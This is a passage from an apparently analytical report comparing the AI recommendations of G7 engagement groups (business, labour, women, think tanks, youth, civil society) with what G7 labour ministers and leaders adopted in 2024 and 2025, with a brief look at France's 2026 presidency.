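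| National and local bodies in which governments, employers and unions monitor AI | Assessment bodies that involve unions | A permanent dialogue between the G7 and the B7 |
| Education about AI for young people and adults | More public investment in education | Degree courses and certificates |
| ILO fundamental rights in all AI policies | The same, including the right to strike | None |
| Help for workers and all businesses, including small ones, to use AI | Free training, preferably in working hours | Incentives and training for small firms |
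| Fair redistribution of AI's benefits among workers and along the value chain | Fair redistribution of productivity gains | None |

The joint statement evidently draws on both groups' earlier texts. In May the B7 had written that ethical investment in AI "will usher industries into the data economy" and expand the labour market. The joint statement repeats the sentence almost exactly, but changes "will" to "could". Its passage on monitoring and bias is a milder version of the L7's. The unions had cited research showing that algorithmic decisions risked making bias worse, whereas the joint statement says only that such decisions "should not risk" doing so. The L7 had raised concerns about workers' intellectual property, and the joint statement covers employers' as well.

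Employers conceded more in principle. Three of the seven requests have no counterpart in the B7's communiqué, including the one on redistribution, a central issue in bargaining between unions and employers. The federations also accepted that algorithmic management could lead to illegal surveillance, which their own text does not mention. They called for "regulatory frameworks" without their usual warning about excessive burdens on companies.

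The unions accepted less precise wording in the joint statement. Their demand for a legal right to consultation became a call for "appropriate consultations" and access to information, which a government could satisfy by issuing guidance to employers. The statement omits their demand for freedom to pass national laws and instead supports interoperability and coordinated responses. It lists freedom of association among the things at risk, but leaves out the allegation that companies already use AI against union organisers. It also doesn't mention the faster pace of work.

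The joint text also leaves out the right to strike. Unions and employers have argued at the ILO since 2012 over whether its convention on freedom of association protects strikes, and a short text on AI was unlikely to settle that dispute. The employers' federations, in turn, left out their investment targets and their insistence that companies should be free to ignore the training advice.

The two sides also offered to help after the summit by reporting on company and industry agreements about AI, sending policy recommendations and taking part in regular three-way talks at the G7. The reports on agreements could be the most useful of these, since they would show whether employers sign contracts that include what their federations have accepted in a statement.

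### From Apulia to Cagliari

The leaders met in Apulia from 13 to 15 June. *Italy's G7 2024 Presidency, AI Safety and the Debate on Its Future* (Davies, 2024) reports that AI was high on the agenda and that Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni invited Pope Francis to the session on it. At the session, the pope called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, which was close to what the W7 wanted, but the leaders did not take it up.

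In their communiqué, the leaders announced an action plan on AI at work and asked the labour ministers to write it. They wanted concrete actions on decent work, workers' rights, retraining and the risks to labour markets. They also supported a voluntary reporting scheme for the Hiroshima code, which partly met T7's request for monitoring.

The labour ministers adopted the plan in Cagliari on 12 and 13 September. The joint statement already welcomes the plan's adoption, so it can hardly have shaped the plan. It also says the leaders endorsed the plan in Apulia, which was three months before the ministers agreed it. Any influence the unions and employers had must have come from their earlier texts or from their contributions to the G7's working group on employment, which the ministers acknowledged.

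The table compares earlier requests with the plan, an annex to the G7 Labour and Employment Ministers' *Towards an Inclusive Human-Centered Approach for New Challenges* (2024).

| Earlier request | Group | What the plan offers |
|---|---|---|
| Collective bargaining over AI | L7 | Promote it "at all levels", including on development, deployment and monitoring |
| Humans in control | L7 | Promote human oversight according to risk; employers should stay responsible for decisions made by AI |
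| Legal right to information and consultation | L7 | Encourage employers to disclose their use of AI and explain it on request |
| Freedom to pass national AI laws | L7 | Enforce existing law; adapt or add rules if there are gaps |
| Limits on surveillance | L7 | Workers' data should serve only legitimate purposes |
| Protection from AI used against unions | L7 | Recognises the risk; no specific measure |
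| Audited impact assessments | W7 | Standards for assessing and testing systems that affect workers' rights and safety; audits and certification for health and safety |
| Study of a basic income for displaced workers | T7 | Social protection and retraining; no basic income |

The unions did best on collective bargaining, where the plan's wording is close to their own. In support, ministers cited OECD surveys in which workers fared better under AI at firms that consulted them. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because firms that consult their staff may also treat them better in other ways.

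The plan's wording, though, borrows most clearly from business. In May the B7 had asked governments to work "closely with businesses to identify the labor market's gaps". The plan repeats this phrase in British spelling, then follows the B7 in referring to public and private employment services, apprenticeships and mid-career retraining, with the same emphasis on small firms. Both texts also mention AI "micro-credentials" and "explanatory toolboxes". Officials probably consulted the B7's communiqué when drafting the plan. The unions' influence is harder to trace, because the OECD and the ILO use much of the same language about risks to workers.

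The ministers went beyond the L7's AI demands on two points. They wanted decent conditions for the people who label and review training data, often in poorer countries. They also proposed strengthening labour authorities' power to enforce the law, with effective sanctions for employers who break it.

The plan consists only of "policy options for G7 members to consider". I count as many as 27 actions in six areas, none of which has a date, a budget or a responsible ministry.

 

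TUAC's *Labour Ministers agree G7 AI plan, but ignore cost-of-living and climate crises* welcomed the commitments on consultation and bargaining, but Veronica Nilsson complained that ministers had "avoided being specific about what they will actually do". She also found them too cautious about job losses. The plan notes limited evidence so far of net job losses and offers support to displaced workers. Luc Triangle of the ITUC wanted employers to negotiate before introducing AI. He also wanted an ILO convention for people who find work through digital platforms, where algorithmic management is often most extensive. The ministers asked the ILO and the OECD to report back on progress but set no deadline.

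## Canada, 2025: recommendations to the Kananaskis summit

Canada held the G7 presidency during a trade dispute over tariffs the United States had imposed on its G7 partners. The business federations wanted the leaders to concentrate on economic security. AI stayed on the agenda, mostly as a source of growth.

| Group | Leadership | Main text |
|---|---|---|
| B7 | Candace Laing, chair; Canadian Chamber of Commerce, host | Communiqué, May 2025 |
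| C7 | Cooperation Canada, lead organisation | Communiqué, April 2025 |
| L7 | Bea Bruske, chair; Canadian Labour Congress, host | Contributions to ministers' and officials' meetings |
| T7 | Paul Samson, convenor; Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), host | *T7 Canada Communiqué*, 5 May 2025 |
| W7 | Beth Woroniuk and Diana Sarosi, co-chairs | Communiqué with an annex of recommendations, 2025 |
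| Y7 | Eunice Oladejo and Harry Obach-Miller, co-chairs; Young Diplomats of Canada, host | Final communiqué, May 2025 |

The Canadian Labour Congress is the country's main union federation, and CIGI is a think tank in Waterloo, Ontario. The names of the Y7 co-chairs come from Young Diplomats of Canada's *Y7 2025 Secretariat*, and those of the W7 co-chairs from the summit magazine *G7 Canada*. Cooperation Canada's announcement of the C7 text names no individual chair. The L7's row lists meetings because no L7 statement to the leaders has been found for 2025.

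### The business case for adoption

B7 (2025) devoted one of its four chapters to AI and digital policy. The federations wrote that G7 countries had built many of the leading AI models, but that their companies seemed slower to use AI than those in some other countries, and that large firms accounted for most of the use. They mainly blamed a lack of skills, shortages of computing power and electricity, and uncertainty about regulation.

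Much of the evidence for this came from companies that sell AI or computing power. IBM supplied the adoption figures. Surveys by Amazon Web Services, the cloud computing company, found that 82% of employers were unsure how to set up AI training and that 44% of European businesses saw regulation as the main barrier to adoption. The surveys may well be accurate, but the 44% figure reflects managers' opinions of regulation, which are weak evidence that lighter rules would lead more firms to use AI.

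The B7 asked G7 governments for:

- more AI in public services, following a toolkit the G7 already had
- financial incentives for companies, better access to cloud computing, and centres of excellence in particular industries to help small firms
- comparable measurements of AI adoption across the G7
- a toolkit on AI and energy, covering new technologies such as small modular nuclear reactors
- partnerships with companies to secure energy and computing power, including across borders
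- publicly accessible computing infrastructure and datasets for start-ups, researchers and small firms
- certificates and degree courses in AI, and money for organisations that retrain workers
- "more pro-innovation policy frameworks", shared standards, and task forces of regulators to consider sandboxes, where companies try out products under supervision and sometimes under relaxed rules
- agreements on the free flow of data across borders, with advice centres to help small firms comply with data rules

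Energy became a major part of the AI recommendations for the first time. The B7 expected computing's energy demand to rise by about 55% between 2025 and 2028, and warned that the United States could face a shortfall of up to 80 gigawatts by 2030. It asked governments to increase supply but did not ask AI companies to use less energy.

The federations set numerical targets in 2024, but their two AI targets for 2025 had no numbers. The federations wanted an "increased percentage" of employees with AI training and an increased percentage of businesses using AI, so any increase would meet the targets.

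On regulation, the B7 described the EU's AI Act as prescriptive and the voluntary Hiroshima AI Process as flexible and "industry-friendly". It did not ask for identical laws. A company can test its product once and sell it in two countries if regulators in both accept the same technical standard as evidence of compliance. To support its argument, the B7 cited a projection that the AI Act would cost companies between €3 billion and €30 billion by 2025. Researchers made those estimates in 2021, when the Act was still a proposal, and a tenfold range is a poor guide to actual compliance costs.

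The B7's AI recommendations also leave out the unions, offering workers training but no say in how employers use AI. In September 2024, the federations signed a joint statement with the L7 that gave workers' representatives a role in introducing AI. The 2025 communiqué does not include that statement among the seven earlier documents it lists as its basis.

### Rights, online abuse and work

Women's organisations asked for the strictest rules, though in far less detail than before. In 2024 the W7 had proposed audits, certification and a specialised national office. Women 7 (2025) asked governments to "institute and ensure maximum public safety protocols and regulations over AI", but did not say what a protocol should contain or who would enforce it. The group described its communiqué as a consolidation of seven years of W7 texts, so it may not have abandoned the earlier proposals, but the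 communiqué does not include them.

The W7's next sentence has a clearer target. It asked governments to deal with the "lack of transparency from billionaire-owned companies" about the risks and limitations of their AI products. Other recommendations were to:

- make gender equality and human rights goals from the design stage
- bring more women into AI, through education and leadership positions
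- involve survivors in action against online abuse
- treat disinformation aimed at women as a threat to national security
- regulate AI's environmental impact, including energy use and waste

The last request conflicts with the B7's plans, at least in emphasis, since the federations wanted more power stations for data centres. Algorithmic bias was the focus of the W7's only AI recommendation in 2023, but here the W7 mentions it as a subject the G7 has already discussed and makes no demand about it. All of these requests are in the annex, which the W7 warned did not necessarily reflect the views of every organisation that signed the main text, so it is harder to say how many groups supported each one.

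Online abuse also worried the youth delegates, who met in Ottawa from 5 to 9 May, according to Young Diplomats of Canada's *Y7 Summit 2025*. Iknoor Khaira and Pentcho Tchomakov co-chaired one of the four negotiating tracks, on AI and digital technology. The track's summary, Young Diplomats of Canada's *Artificial Intelligence & Digital Technology*, lists five priorities: digital learning, democracy, the protection of young people online, inclusion and "responsible AI governance". The first four concern the internet as much as AI, and the summary does not explain what the fifth would require of governments or companies. It also does not mention the Universal Charter of Digital Rights, for which the 2023 Y7 had set a 2025 deadline.

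The civil society group, the C7, finished first. Cooperation Canada's *2025 C7 Communiqué* (2025), published on 17 April as the C7 summit closed, is a short announcement of the communiqué, which partners around the world had endorsed. The announcement calls for global cooperation in response to conflict, climate change and inequality. It does not mention AI, but it is only a few sentences long, so it is a poor guide to what the communiqué contains.

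The Canadian Labour Congress reported in *2025 Labour 7 continues to raise concerns about the G7 labour and employment agenda* (2025) that the L7 had spoken about AI, workforce resilience and labour market participation at the G7's employment working group and at ministerial meetings. The L7 had also lobbied for the labour ministers to meet under Canada's presidency. TUAC's Veronica Nilsson again spoke for the unions, this time alongside Bruske.

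### Advanced AI and autonomous weapons

Think 7 (T7), the think tank group, came closest to the concerns of AI safety researchers. In the preamble to its *T7 Canada Communiqué* (2025), it considered what might happen if AI systems took over more of AI research and development. Each generation of systems could then speed up the development of the next. T7 thought this could lead to "exponential gains in AI cognitive capabilities", with scientific and economic benefits but also "new global-scale risks". It expected governments to need new forms of international cooperation to manage these risks.

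On AI, the T7 mainly asked for a shared G7 knowledge base on AI markets, to help competition authorities enforce the law more consistently. The authorities would track mergers between model developers, dependence on a few suppliers of computing power, exclusive distribution deals and the movement of skilled staff. The T7 presented the knowledge base as a tool for fair competition. Some of this information would also help a government work out who could build the most powerful systems, but not whether a particular system was dangerous.

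The T7 also suggested a Digital Governance Council, in which civil society, technical experts and independent regulators would recommend safeguards and support national regulators. The council was the closest thing to an oversight body in the T7's text, but it would cover the whole digital economy rather than AI alone. The T7's most concrete security proposal was an observatory to track each country's move to encryption that can withstand quantum computers, which may one day break the encryption that protects bank transfers and government messages.

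In its communiqué, the B7 cited companies' safety frameworks as an argument for flexible regulation. In these documents, AI developers typically set out which dangerous capabilities they will test for and what they will do if they find them. The B7 said the frameworks' wide adoption demonstrated "the private sector's ability to advance responsible innovation". But the frameworks are promises written by the companies themselves, and the B7 offered no evidence on how well developers kept them and did not ask governments to check.

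The B7's AI recommendations and the T7 and W7 communiqués contain no specific request for tests of advanced AI before release, government AI safety institutes or measures to prevent people losing control of AI systems. A government could interpret the W7's phrase "maximum public safety protocols" to include any of these. The subject was already fairly well known by then. *G7 Canada*, the magazine in which the W7 co-chairs wrote about women's rights, also had an article by Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, on how advances in AI were "shifting the balance between opportunities and risks".

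The groups disagreed much more openly about autonomous weapons. W7 wanted the G7 to lead negotiations to prohibit those that target people and to require "meaningful human control" over all others. T7 asked the G7 to commit to "leading the responsible development" of AI-enabled autonomous weapons. Two years earlier, the think tanks had instead urged the leaders to reflect on a ban.

The T7 proposed a tiered system based on levels of autonomy, which would let governments apply stricter rules to a weapon that selects its own targets than to one that only helps a soldier aim. The T7 wanted the system to comply with international law and complement existing mechanisms, but did not say which tier, if any, governments should forbid. As written, the W7's recommendation would begin with a prohibition rather than a programme of development like the T7's. The two positions could be compatible if the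 highest tier covered weapons that attack people without human control and the G7 banned that tier.

### The leaders' statement on AI

The leaders issued no single communiqué at Kananaskis. They agreed joint statements on particular subjects, and Canada published a chair's statement, which did not require consensus. A Canadian official told reporters that the members could not agree a joint statement on Ukraine because the United States wanted weaker language than the others, according to the broadcaster Global News. The leaders did agree on AI, and on 17 June they issued the *G7 Leaders' Statement on AI for Prosperity* (G7, 2025).

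The statement has four main commitments: more AI in government, more AI in small and medium-sized firms, action on AI's energy needs, and partnerships to widen access in developing countries. An annex, the G7 AI Adoption Roadmap, expands on the commitment to small and medium-sized firms with plans for a blueprint based on successful cases, exchanges of skilled staff, and a toolkit for companies that deploy AI.

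| Request | Group | Response in the AI statement |
|---|---|---|
| More AI in public services | B7 | A "GovAI Grand Challenge", workshops to solve practical problems, and a network of government experts |
| Incentives and computing power for small firms | B7 | Continued investment in adoption programmes, including access to computing power |
| A toolkit on AI and energy | B7 | A work plan by the end of 2025 |
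| Pro-innovation rules and sandboxes | B7 | None |
| Regulation of AI for public safety | W7 | None |
| Openness about risks from AI companies | W7 | Publicity for the voluntary reporting scheme under the Hiroshima code |
| Regulation of AI's environmental impact | W7 | Support for more efficient models and data centres |
| More women in AI | W7 | Encouragement for girls to study science and technology; more women in AI "at all levels" |
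| Shared monitoring of AI markets | T7 | None |
| A ban on some autonomous weapons | W7 | None |
| Tiers of autonomy for weapons | T7 | None |

The G7 leaders described the AI they wanted as "secure, responsible, and trustworthy". They used the word "safe" only when citing the title of the labour ministers' 2024 action plan. On work, they promised to advance that plan and develop a voluntary compendium of best practices. They did not mention unions or collective bargaining, which the plan had promoted.

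Laing (2025), in *Our Statement on the 2025 G7 Leaders Summit*, welcomed the outcomes as "a positive sign" and noted how well they matched the B7's priorities. Her organisation, the Canadian Chamber of Commerce, then published *Alignment of G7 Joint Statements with B7 Recommendations* (2025), which pairs nine commitments in the AI statement with B7 requests and finds "clear uptake".

Some of the pairs match closely, such as those on public services and small firms, but others match only loosely. The B7 had asked governments to implement agreements on data flows, and the leaders only repeated that data flows were important. The B7 had also wanted shared AI standards and classifications, and the leaders promised to identify "opportunities and challenges" with standards bodies and others.

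In its comparison, the Chamber claims no match for the requests on pro-innovation policy frameworks, the measurement of AI adoption or task forces on sandboxes. The first and last of these concern regulation. The leaders therefore gave business most of what it wanted on promotion, but they did not promise it looser rules or promise the W7 tighter ones.

It is also hard to tell how much the B7 influenced the statement. Its communiqué appeared about a month before the summit, and the Canadian government had its own reasons to promote AI. Hemmadi (2025) reported in *Canada wants to be the world's government AI lab* that Prime Minister Mark Carney's government was already presenting AI as a way to make federal departments more productive. Hemmadi also described the leaders' statement as "far lighter on regulatory talk" than earlier G7 texts, which is a fair reading.

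Canadian unions criticised the summit before it began. On 12 June, Bea Bruske, president of the Canadian Labour Congress, said it was "out of step with the real struggles people are facing" (Bruske, 2025). Her main concern was layoffs, and she called the invitation to US President Donald Trump a "slap in the face" to workers.

Two of the leaders' promises produced documents before the end of the year. A work plan on energy and AI followed in October (Kirton, *G7 AI Governance*, 2025). In December the labour ministers met online with representatives of the B7 and L7, and Canada's Patty Hajdu launched the compendium on the responsible use of AI (Government of Canada, *Minister Hajdu met with G7 labour and employment ministers*, 2025). The ministers reaffirmed in their communiqué what the leaders had agreed in June (G7, 2025). The compendium can show employers what good practice looks like,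 but it gives workers no legal right to it. The right to information and consultation that the L7 had sought in 2024 would still depend on national governments.

### France, 2026

Early evidence from France's presidency shows more continuity in themes than in particular demands. In the 2026 B7 text, the Canadian Chamber of Commerce again stressed skills and called investment in people "an economic imperative" at a time of rapid technological change. The youth delegates, who met in Paris from 17 to 20 May, were gloomier. The G7 Youth Summit's *Final Communiqué* (2026) treats "technological disruptions" as part of a "polycrisis", in which economic, geopolitical and ecological problems make each other worse, and calls on the leaders to act urgently. These passages are too general to show whether either group hardened or dropped its 2025 requests on AI.
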